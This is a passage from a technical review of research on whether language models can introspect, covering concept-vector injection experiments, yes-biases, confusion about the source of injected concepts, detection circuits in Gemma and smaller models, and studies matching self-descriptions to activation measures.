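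Detection rates for real injections were higher, at roughly 30% to 60% in the layers tested. Some of Qwen's "yes" answers therefore come from a bias that the script and the steering produce together, and that plain factual questions don't reveal. The rest may be detection, but an injected thought may also be more plausible for Qwen than a pair of hands, in which case the same bias would produce more false claims about thoughts.

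Lederman and Mahowald also showed the steered model a transcript of the script and asked whether the model in the transcript had received an injection. The steered model had no evidence either way, yet at many layers it answered "yes" about the other model about as often as it did about itself. At some early layers it answered "yes" much less often about the other model, and in an earlier version of their paper they took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. They have since lost confidence in that reading. The transcript made the prompt much longer, and when they rewrote the long prompt to be about Qwen itself, the "yes" rate was also low. A short prompt about another model, called "Chat", sharply raised the rate for the other model. That rate often remained below Qwen's rate for itself, so some of the gap may be real.

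Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured the bias more directly in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Instead of counting answers, they measured how far an injection moved the model's preference for "Yes" over "No":

Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with injection − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without injection,

where a logit is the score the network gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. This measure picks up a push that is too weak to change a firm "no". They calculated Δ for a question about an injected thought and for factual questions such as the one about breathing underwater, at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The two values had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.006 logits, with an uncertainty of 0.033. In this model, an injection pushes the detection question towards "yes" exactly as much as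 it pushes a question about breathing underwater. A "yes" from Llama-3.1-8B is therefore no evidence that it has detected anything.

The two large models behave differently. Lederman and Mahowald read these models' intermediate layers with the logit lens and found that steering mostly left the odds of "yes" on factual questions at or below their normal level. On the detection question, steering raised the odds of "yes" in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even when the model went on to answer "no".

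### Choosing which of five sentences was altered

Another way to deal with the bias is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". Hahami and colleagues gave models five numbered sentences, added a concept vector to the tokens of one of them, and asked which sentence had the injected thought. They took the digit with the highest logit as the answer. They made each sentence in a set the target in turn, so a model that always chose the same number, or the same sentence, would score 20%.

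At the best layer and strength, Llama-8B chose correctly about 88% of the time and a 3-billion-parameter Llama about 65%. A 1-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. So Llama-8B has information about where the injection is and can use it to pick a number, which a yes-or-no question would not have revealed because the model's "yes" is uninformative.

The result depends heavily on the setting. In a harder version with ten sentences, where chance is 10%, Llama-8B averaged only 16.8% over all the layers and strengths tested. Training also matters, since the 1-billion-parameter model's average rose from 9.6% to 60.6% after Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of the task.

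The forced choice also tests something narrower than detection, because the question states that one sentence has an injection. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model would have detected the injection unprompted. A simple mechanism might be enough to produce that answer. If the altered sentence has unusual activations and later tokens attend to it more, its number could become the most likely answer without the network representing that anyone had interfered. To check this, researchers could leave the activations alone and make the text of one sentence odd, for example by writing it in another language. If the model picked that sentence just as readily, its choice would reflect oddness in general.

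Hahami and colleagues ran a test that is relevant to the "overly intense" remark in Lindsey's "all caps" transcript. They injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. With abstract concepts and the best settings, three Gemma models from Google scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, against a chance level of 50%. Information about strength can therefore affect a model's answer. But the untrained Llama models averaged below 50% across settings, so at some settings they tended to pick the weaker injection. Choosing between two numbers is also very different from volunteering the word "intense", which a model might write at any strength.

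### Noticing an injection or noticing anything odd

Even an unbiased "yes" could be a response to any irregularity. "I detect an injected thought" combines the detection claim that something unusual is present with the claim that it got there because someone altered the activations. The second claim counts as elaboration because it is about origin. In a standard experiment, both claims are true on injection trials and false on sham trials, so the results cannot show which one the model's answer depends on.

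Singh and colleagues separated them with a "gaslight" condition. The prompt opens with several lines that tell the model it is obsessed with a concept, cannot stop thinking about it and must bring it up in every response. The experimenters do not change the model's activations. The model then gets the usual explanation and is asked whether it has received an injected thought. The table gives the share of trials in which each of three of the models claimed an injection.

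| Model | No intervention | Real injection | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma would pass a standard test, with some hits and no false positives, but it claimed an injection more than four times as often when only the prompt had changed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly distinguished the two conditions. It claimed injections more often on real injection trials than on sham trials, but this may be due to the bias that Hahami and colleagues found in the same model. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which came closest to reproducing Lindsey's pattern, also reported injections when only the prompt had changed.

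The question partly causes these errors. A model that has just read twenty lines about its obsession with sushi cannot answer that the prompt is responsible, and "a thought was injected" is not an absurd description of what happened. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with three options. Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows under one of their two prompts:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
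|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Real injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt only | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model reported some kind of interference on about 78% of real injections, compared with 34% of trials without any. When it reported interference, it attributed it to injection 52% of the time on real injections, which is close to a coin toss, and 38% of the time on prompt-only trials. Its reports that something is unusual are therefore much more reliable than its reports of the source. The word "injection" is still slightly informative, since the model chose it more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, though the rates varied widely between concepts.

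The location of the injections may explain some of the confusion. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and strength at which each model was most accurate, and the best layers were all between 2 and 8. Lindsey's best layer was two-thirds of the way through the network. Adding a word's vector at layer 2 is similar to changing the words in the model's input, so the model probably can't easily tell the two apart. But the search also included late layers, where the models were less accurate.

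However, not every oddity produces a "yes", since Lederman and Mahowald's out-of-place "Bread." never did on sham trials. The gaslight prompt is much longer and influences what the model is inclined to say, so it may disturb the activations in ways a single stray word does not. Singh and colleagues grant that a model could monitor its own states without knowing how they arose. Their result is evidence against the origin the model states, but it leaves open what kind of process produces the "yes".

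### When a model reports an injected concept as something it sees

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, give researchers another way to test claims about origin, because a model can mistake an injected concept for part of the picture. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models. They told each model in the prompt that the experimenter might inject thoughts and that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then filled in three fields: the main object it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was.

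Their main results come from Gemma-3-27B. They showed the model a plain grey image and added a concept vector at layer 37 of 62 while it wrote its answer. The model claimed an injection on 44.7% of 150 trials, and on 34.7% it also named the right concept without claiming to see it. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. Random vectors of the same relative strength never produced a "yes", and concept vectors never changed a correct "no" on 100 factual questions.

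The researchers checked whether steering alone could explain why the model named the planted word. Under the same steering, they asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. The model gave the planted word on 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about an injection and scored answers with the same exact-match rule. This is evidence against the content-agnostic hypothesis for this model, since steering alone rarely produced the word. No other model showed such an advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, claimed an injection on 61% of concept trials and 9% of random-vector trials, but named the concept on only 3.3%.

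Gemma was much less reliable about where the concept came from. On 22.7% of the grey-image trials, it listed the planted concept as the object it saw. Doubling the strength raised this to 51%. Adding the vector to the part of the network that processes the image had a larger effect, as these selected results show.

| What the researchers added, and where | Concept reported as seen | Injection claimed |
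|---|---|---|
| Concept, while writing the answer (layer 37) | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Concept, at the image tokens (layer 5) | 62.0% | 0% |
| Concept, inside the image encoder | 43.3% | 0% |
| Random vector, at the image tokens (layer 21) | 0% | 46.0% |

The rows also differ in the vector's strength and in how the researchers made it, so location is not the only possible cause of the differences. Still, in the image-token rows, the model flagged meaningless noise as an injection but took a meaningful concept for part of the picture. This suggests that it claims an injection when something does not fit, and does not mention a concept that fits the image.

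When a pizza vector makes the model report seeing a pizza in a blank image, its answer is grounded in the planted state and has the correct content, but it gives the wrong origin. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found the opposite error. With a reworded prompt and no intervention, Gemma reported an injected thought on 93% of images of objects. The thoughts it named were associations with what it saw, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog, so they were not arbitrary.

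The mistake also occurs in ordinary tasks. The researchers asked for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while adding the vector for an object that was not in the picture, and up to 87% of the captions mentioned it. Direct questions about whether the object was in the image got a "yes" only 12% to 19% of the time, compared with 7% without an injection. A model can therefore describe an object as present in a caption but deny that it is there when asked directly.

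Small changes to the test had large effects. Showing an unrelated object instead of a grey image cut Gemma's detection rate from 44.7% to 15.3%. Without the sentence saying that thoughts were separate from the image, Gemma reported 65% of concepts as seen, up from 23%. Asking about the injection before asking what the model saw reduced detection to zero.

In that last case, the information was still there. From half of the concepts, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations that separated trials leaning towards "yes" from trials leaning towards "no". When they added this direction on trials with the other half, the model claimed an injection on 80% of trials, and on 38.7% it also named the right concept without claiming to see it. Under the standard prompt, however, adding the same direction raised false alarms to 83%, and the model invented thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness".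 So a model that answers "no" may still have usable information, but making it readier to say "yes" is not a safe way to extract it.

### A null result in eight open models

The largest negative result comes from Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara's method, OWMI, was to alter a model's computation while it processed an ordinary benchmark question, then ask whether anything had changed. The alterations included setting activations to zero, scaling them, adding noise and replacing them with other activations. Unlike concept injection, they do not plant an idea for the model to name. Ferrara tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters.

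The headline figure is an AUROC of about 0.5007, from 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham trials. A statistical test for equivalence puts the true value below 0.5015, so the reports are useless for telling the two kinds of trial apart. These pairs come from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. All eight models together supplied 508 pairs in a separate test, which Ferrara summarised with the statistic

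d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-positive rate and z converts a rate into the matching point on a normal curve. A value of zero means no discrimination. The result was 0.0000, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.043. Individual models contributed between 10 and 94 pairs, so the evidence about most of them is thin.

The null result largely reflects answers that hardly vary, since a constant answer gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the network contains. In the eight-model test, Qwen2.5-7B's usable answers, from 94 intervention trials and 96 sham trials, were all that nothing had changed. On 95% of intervention trials and 89% of sham trials, Mistral-7B's answer was that something had changed.

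Ferrara ran two checks for whether there was anything to report. In one, a positive control, he fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 examples of an intervention that replaces the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, then tested it on 100 new directions. The model answered "yes" on all 100 intervention trials and "no" on all 100 sham trials, so the test can register a grounded answer when a model gives one. This does not show that the fine-tuned model introspects, since training may have given it a reflex like the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues describe.

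The other check used linear probes to distinguish intervention from sham. At the layer where the intervention took place, the probes were 95.8% accurate in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% accurate in Mistral-7B on 48 held-out examples. At later layers, they made no errors. The information was therefore available close to the point where the model writes its answer, and Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the report. However, the probes had the advantage of learning from labeled examples. The only model that also had examples was the fine-tuned one, and it succeeded.

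Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but the confidence rating it gave with each answer averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. A single answer therefore contained an invented claim, which the model would have made with or without the intervention, and a confidence rating that partly depended on the intervention.

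This result is uncertain, partly because it is the largest of eight estimates and Ferrara did not correct for having looked at all eight. Disturbing a network might also lower its confidence in any answer. To show that the rating is about the model's own computation, a researcher would need to ask for confidence on unrelated questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, during the same interventions.

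Ferrara also added random vectors to the activations as a comparison. GLM-4-9B claimed a change on 6.7% of intervention trials and 4.5% of sham trials, but on 38.0% of trials with a random vector. Phi-4 also claimed a change about twice as often with a random vector as with the intervention. Ferrara takes this to mean that the reports respond to disturbance in general and not to the particular thing he altered. That is reasonable, but it complicates the null result, because it means that some of these models' answers respond to some changes in their activations. However, OWMI has no unrelated questions with the answer "no", so the extra claims could come from the familiar bias towards "yes".

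### Why the null and the positive results can both be right

Model size explains part of the conflict. Ferrara's largest model has about 15 billion parameters, while the clearest positive results come from Claude Opus 4.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma-3-27B. Ferrara's findings are close to what Hahami and colleagues would predict for a small model, whose yes-or-no answers would carry no information even though its activations do. But size doesn't explain all of the conflict, because Qwen2.5-72B detected nothing in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

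The interventions also differ. A concept vector pushes the activations in a direction that the network already uses, whereas zeroing or scaling them has no particular meaning. Models that detect concept vectors can still miss most meaningless changes. Opus 4.1 missed most random vectors even at high strength, and Gemma detected none of the 150 added during its answer. OWMI may therefore have tested changes that even the successful models would miss, though the results for GLM-4-9B and Phi-4 show that this is not true of every model. The timing of the intervention probably matters less. Ferrara intervened only while the model processed the prompt, but Qwen3-235B's detection rate hardly changed when Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the answer.

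Prompts may matter most. Ferrara's models had to answer in a fixed data format, after a benchmark question unrelated to introspection. The model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested barely reacted to an injection until the prompt included a document about introspection. In Gemma-3-27B, just changing the order of two questions eliminated detection. A model that always answers "no" under one prompt may well distinguish injection trials from control trials under another.

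The studies also choose their settings differently. Lindsey reported results for the best combination of layer and strength, as did Singh and colleagues, while Ferrara's main test used a single layer that he had not selected for good detection. This choice can matter a lot. Llama-8B looks impressive at its best setting but close to chance on average. The best setting shows what a model can do under favourable conditions, but the average is closer to the situation of an evaluator who has a report from ordinary use and does not know which layer matters.

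Gemma-3-27B detected 10.9% of injections in one study and 44.7% in another that used different prompts, layers and strengths. Running concept vectors through OWMI on this model, with both studies' prompts and the gaslight condition, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from how researchers question them.

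## Tracing detection and identification inside the network

After saying that it detects an injected thought, a model may name the thought correctly or incorrectly, which suggests that detection and identification come from different computations. Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of answers, so researchers have altered parts of the network during injection trials to see which claims change. If resetting one group of components removes the claim "I detect an injected thought" but leaves the model able to name the thought, the two claims depend at least partly on different computations, even when they appear in one sentence.

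Lindsey suggested a possible mechanism but did not trace one. A single layer could detect anomalies if it had a neuron for each direction in which the activations might stray from normal.

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the detection circuit in Gemma-3-27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 38.2% of injections on average and gave no false alarms. To measure identification separately, they wrote the model's answer up to "The thought is about" and let it finish. This *forced naming* tests whether the model can name the concept correctly when it does not have to decide whether one is there.

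### A default "no" that an injection switches off

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector on its own. The researchers replaced each part's output with its average value from trials without an injection. Replacing the attention output of whole layers had little effect. Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injection trial into a trial without one.

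The researchers then broke the MLPs' computation into features using *transcoders*, which are separately trained stand-ins for the MLPs. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the first word of the answer towards "No", and took the top 200 as candidate *gates*. The highest-ranked gate, in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to words that come just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". It is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

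A second group of features, the *evidence carriers*, suppresses the gates. Carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger, and each responds most strongly to its own set of directions. Some are specific to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions and are active for several unrelated concepts. Most carriers are in the layers just after the injection, with a peak at layer 38, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61. When the researchers reset the carriers to their no-injection values with the injection still in place, the activity of the top gate roughly doubled. The injection therefore activates carriers, which suppress the gates, and the model answers "yes" instead of its default "no".

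This mechanism is more complicated than a push towards "yes". Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no real difference to detection. If the answer depended only on how far a vector v pointed along some direction w, the push would be w·v. Reversing the vector would change the push to −w·v, so at most one of the two directions could produce a "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by adding the difference between two concept vectors in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected.

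The circuit may still account for some of the bias towards "yes" in other experiments. The gates respond to "no" in ordinary text, so suppressing them could make the model less likely to answer "no" to other strange questions, such as whether it can feel hands. Researchers could test this by resetting the gates while a steered model answers such questions.

### Losing the detection but keeping the name

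The clearest evidence that the two claims have different sources comes from resetting each group of features during injection trials and measuring both claims.

| Features reset to no-injection values | Detection | Forced naming |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. When the model now denied detecting anything, it could often still name the concept once the researchers wrote "yes" for it. The carriers matter more for naming, probably because many of them represent the concept itself. Detection and identification therefore overlap early in the circuit and separate later, where signals from different concepts converge on the same gates.

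The gates are also partly sufficient for detection. Copying their values from injection trials into trials with no concept vector made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Copying the carriers' values raised the rate to only about 10.5%.

Detection peaks when researchers inject at middle layers, while forced naming improves towards the late layers. A late injection can push the model almost directly towards a word, but it leaves few layers for computing a "yes" to whether anything was injected. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami et al., 2025), an earlier paper, found a similar constraint when models had to say which of five sentences was altered. The correct sentence number emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20, and injections at layer 20 failed.

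Researchers know less about how the name of a planted concept reaches the answer. One possible route is through the representations described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in an activation at each layer affects the words the model later produces, averaged over 1,000 prompts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings from the first third of the layers were mostly noise. Later layers showed coherent concepts, and the final layers showed the word the model was about to write. A planted concept may get its name through these representations whether or not the detection circuit has responded to it.

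### Why the model notices garlic but not silk

Gemma's detection rate averaged 38.2% but varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It always detected "garlic" and nearly always "chocolate" and "trees", but never "silk", "mirrors" or "irony". It tended to do well with concrete, distinctive things and often did badly with abstract terms and generic nouns. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, so evaluators can't assume that two models will detect the same concepts.

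Longer vectors were not easier to detect. The correlation between a vector's length and its detection rate was −0.15. Gemma's answers are therefore unlikely to come from the simple rule that Singh and colleagues described, which reports an alteration whenever an activation is long enough. Concepts that the model fails to detect also reduce the gates' activity, but less than the concepts it detects.

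A denial from Gemma is therefore weak evidence. If half of all trials are injections, a "no" is right only about 62% of the time, since 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.618) ≈ 0.62. For "silk", it is right only about half the time. As with Opus 4.1, some denials contain traces of the injected concept. When "irony" was injected, for example, Gemma's denial included a comparison of itself to "a character in a philosophical joke".

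A "yes" is much stronger evidence, but only under the tested prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10. With some higher numbers, the model began to confabulate, and "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples.

### How training makes a "yes" informative

Before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma's claims of detection did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. Macar and colleagues found that the base model claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of sham trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at all but the highest strength. The gates' characteristic response to an injection was also much weaker in the base model, and no single layer stood out as layer 45 does in the post-trained model.

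To find out which stage of training makes the difference, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from every stage. After pretraining, OLMo's developers trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. False alarms fell to nearly zero only after DPO. Macar and colleagues also ran their own versions of DPO on 5,000 pairs, starting from the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint.

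| OLMo model | Hit rate minus false-positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released, after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released, after DPO | +9.8 |
| Own DPO run | +14.4 |
| Own DPO run, preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Own DPO run, preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Own run on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 |

The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter more than their subject. Training only on pairs about mathematics still gave a difference of +7.8 points, so the model did not need examples of introspection. But even after the standard DPO run, OLMo both detected and named the concept on only 7% of injection trials. Similar training raised the difference in Gemma's base model to just +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 in the released model, so other parts of Gemma's training must also contribute.

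A fall in false alarms can mean that the model has become better at telling injections from shams, or only that it says "yes" less often, whether or not there was an injection. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, found evidence of the second explanation in OLMo. They disturbed a sentence's activations by randomly setting some to zero or adding random noise. When OLMo had to choose which of two sentences they had disturbed, the base model did better than chance, and every later checkpoint was more than 95% accurate. When they asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, OLMo rarely answered "yes". Their comparison of training stages suggests that DPO made OLMo less likely to say "yes" when uncertain, without making it less able to detect the disturbance.

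Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed a related OLMo model through pretraining. They altered one of nine sentences and asked the model which it was, so chance accuracy was 11.1%. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe could find the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, but the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, without any post-training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. A probe reached 37.2% accuracy in a network with random weights, which shows that an injection can leave a readable trace even in an untrained network.

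These high scores came from very strong injections at the first layer, using vectors four times as long as a typical activation. At layer 6, the base model's accuracy was only 37.7%. Choosing a sentence is also a different task from deciding whether anything happened, so the studies do not contradict each other. Most likely, pretraining gives the model usable information about disturbances, and preference training adds a default "no" that makes its "yes" informative.

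### Detections that do not reach the answer

Macar and colleagues found that a learned default of "no" also hides some true detections in post-trained models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a similar loss when they used the logit lens to read the intermediate layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply over the last two or three layers. They suggest, without having tested it, that post-training might penalise claims of detection, that such claims might be rare in pretraining text, or that the model might default to "no" when a question is unusual.

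The wording of the question affects how accurately the model reports injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of sham trials with a correct "no". When they described the injection accurately to the model, balanced accuracy ranged from 42% to 70%, depending on the rest of the prompt. When they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it ranged from 68% to 84%. However, the model could answer that question just because the concept was active, without detecting any intervention.

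Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to improve the model's reports and added it on every trial. After training on 400 concepts, detection on 100 other concepts rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. The network evidently had information that its ordinary answers left out. But the vector also made the model worse at recognising answers that the researchers had written in its place. It identified 16.1% of them as not its own, down from 36.3%. The vector seems to make the model more assertive in general, so it correctly reports detecting a thought more often but also more often claims answers it did not write.

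### Gate heads and router heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues traced a circuit in three smaller models, using a task that needs no grader, in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). The model reads ten labelled words. The researchers add a concept vector at one of the words or at none, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use its own earlier words as evidence. On injection trials, the models chose the right label 44% to 66% of the time, versus 10% for guessing among the ten words.

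The study identified two groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 *gate heads* affect whether the model names any position, and in a later layer, one or two *router heads* affect which position it names. The researchers tested the gate heads by replacing their outputs during an injection with their outputs from a run without one. To separate the two roles, they started from a run without an injection, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another.

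| Model | "None" after an injection | "None" with gate heads reset | Answer matches gate heads' word | Answer matches router heads' word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 4.9% | 40.1% |

An answer such as "6" combines two claims, that something happened and that it happened at the word labelled 6. The network computes these claims in largely different places. Because the second claim is about location, the study does not explain how a model names a concept.

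The two studies also use "gate" for different things. In Gemma-3-27B, the gates are MLP features that promote "no" and become less active after an injection. In the study by Zou and colleagues, the gate heads are attention heads whose outputs after an injection make the model more likely to name a position. That study examined only attention heads because information has to travel from the altered word to the answer. Each study may therefore have found part of a larger mechanism.

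Zou and colleagues argue that the network regulates its report before it produces an answer. When they reset the gate heads, the model still answered "none" 54% to 76% of the time, even though the router heads had outputs from an injection. Location information was available, but the model often did not report it. They take this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, because the network does not translate the disturbance directly into a label.

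The result counts against a direct translation, but it is weak evidence for metacognition, because a burglar alarm with a sensor in each room and a master switch would behave the same way. The gate heads might also control when the model answers "none" to ordinary questions about a list. If so, they would have no special connection with the model's own states. Running the same intervention on such questions would test this.

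They also argue that the models do not simply detect anomalies, because random vectors of the same length produced no more position reports than no injection at all. However, they kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best and did not select the random vectors this way. Fornasiere and colleagues, who disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, found that eight models could locate meaningless noise at least 80% of the time. Whether a model responds to noise therefore depends on how researchers apply it.

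The same study's more informative comparison is between concepts that the models located well and concepts they located badly. An attention head reads from an earlier word by comparing its *query* with that word's *key*. The well-located concepts changed the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as the badly located ones, but the part of the change that the query picked up was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. As in Gemma-3-27B, a report depends more on whether the network is set up to read a particular change than on the size of the change.

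### Claims without a circuit

Most of the evidence for the carriers and gates comes from a single model, and the gate and router heads come from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Both studies used artificial disturbances. Zou and colleagues added vectors three to six times as long as the activation they altered, which may be unlike anything in ordinary use. The same components might play no part when a model reports that it is unsure of an answer. No one has checked whether Gemma's gates also become less active when only the prompt is strange, as in the gaslight condition. If they do, the circuit supports the claim that something is unusual but not that someone injected it.

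Neither study traced a circuit for elaborations. When "garlic" was injected, Gemma wrote that it could "practically smell it", but the graders scored only whether the model detected and named the concept. Macar and colleagues measured how activations at layer 45 differed between detected and undetected concepts, then steered the model along that direction on ordinary prompts, which made its replies sound more surprised. Using the difference at layer 37 instead made them more assertive but no more surprised. This is partial evidence that the excited tone of these reports, such as an "oh wow", may be a side effect of how the network processes an injection.

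That would not explain the remark about the smell. To test where the remark comes from, researchers could start the model's answer on sham trials with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It's about garlic" and let the model continue. If the model mentions the smell as often as it does after a real injection, the remark probably comes from the word "garlic" and what people usually write about it.

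## Matching the words of a report to measured activations

Researchers can check whether an elaboration varies with something measurable in the network, even if they haven't identified a circuit for elaborations. They let a model describe itself freely, or ask it to rate a state with a number, and record its activations as it answers. If the model wrote "intense" mostly when its activations were unusually large, the word might depend on them. Such studies have found several correlations, but none shows that a particular word in a report is grounded.

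### A thousand observations in one answer

Zachary Pedram Dadfar, an independent researcher, ran the main study of free descriptions, *When Models Examine Themselves*. He prompts a model to write 1,000 numbered "pulls" in a single answer. In each one, the model should examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", without answering it, and invent words for anything it finds. It should finish with one word for what happens, or with nothing. Dadfar reasons that the model will run out of stock answers learned in training before it reaches 1,000 pulls. The prompt contains none of the words he later counts.

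He ran this prompt 50 times on Llama 3.1 70B and recorded the activations at layer 5 of 80 for every token. He reduced each token's activation vector to its norm, or length, and calculated several measures from each run's series of norms. *Lag-1 autocorrelation* is the correlation between each norm and the one before it, which is high when large values tend to follow large values. He also calculated the maximum norm, the standard deviation, which measures how much the norms vary, and low-frequency spectral power, which measures the strength of slow rises and falls.

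Dadfar then counted how often words from each family of related words appeared in each run and correlated the counts with the measures. He repeated the experiment with a second model, Qwen2.5-32B. As a control, he had both models use the same words about outside things, such as loops in roller coasters and knitting.

| Model | Words | Measure | r, self-examination | r, outside things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
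| Llama | "loop", "recursive", "circular" | Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Llama | "surge", "intensify", "crescendo" | Maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | "mirror", "reflect" | Slow variation | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | "expand", "widen" | Slow variation | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | "resonance", "echo" | Maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Llama wrote about nine times as many "loop" words per run in the control, but their number no longer tracked the autocorrelation. Dadfar concludes that the match depends on the model examining itself, not on the words alone. "Surge" is the exception, since it goes with large activations whatever the model is describing.

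"Shimmer" was too rare in ordinary runs to test, so Dadfar made a steering vector from the difference between Llama's activations on "glint" when it was examining itself and when it was describing light on a lake. He then compared 70 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair steered and the other not. In pairs where steering increased the variability of the norms more, it also tended to increase "shimmer" words more (r = 0.36).

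### Other explanations for "loop"

The control for "loop" is weak because it has only 25 runs. The 95% interval around its correlation of 0.05 extends from about −0.35 to 0.44, and the difference between the two "loop" correlations is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10). The differences for "mirror" and "expand" are much clearer.

Dadfar reports nine tests, and all stay significant when he corrects for nine. But five word families and five measures make 25 possible pairs for Llama alone, and he mentions three other pairs that did not hold up. A strict correction for 25 tests would raise the p-value for "loop" from 0.002 to 0.05, the usual threshold. He chose the pairs by meaning but did not register them in advance. He says he identified the word families in other models before collecting any activations, but he also describes building them from words in the Llama and Qwen runs.

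Text length is another problem, because longer runs contain more of every word. Dadfar chose not to adjust for it, arguing that deeper self-examination produces longer text. Instead, he tested ten ordinary words against five measures. Sixteen of the 50 correlations were significant, when chance would give two or three. Most involved spectral power, which grows with length. Dividing by the number of tokens corrected for this in Qwen, where "mirror" kept a correlation of 0.60 and no ordinary word exceeded 0.13.

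For autocorrelation in Llama, however, the word "pull" reached 0.40, almost as high as "loop". "Pull" is the prompt's own word for a step, so its count may largely reflect how many steps the model wrote out. Adjusting for it would give a partial correlation of

r = (0.44 − 0.40c) / √[(1 − 0.40²)(1 − c²)],

where c is the correlation between the two word counts. If c were 0.6, for example, the result would be 0.27, which is not significant with 50 runs.

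Repetitive text could also produce the match. A model stuck repeating a passage that contains "loop" writes the word again each time. If the repeated passage has a different typical norm from the rest of the run, the lag-1 autocorrelation rises too. When Dadfar measured how steering changed the model's vocabulary, he excluded nine runs that had fallen into repetition because the looping inflated the counts. For the "loop" correlation, he reports that it remains when he removes outliers (0.38) or uses ranks (0.36). A few extreme runs are therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but milder repetition still could. In that case "loop" would be true, but the model could have learned it by reading its own text, which fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

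A better control would keep the format and change only the subject, by asking for 1,000 numbered observations about a roller coaster. Dadfar used the numbered format to ask about a forest at dawn, but only to see which words appeared.

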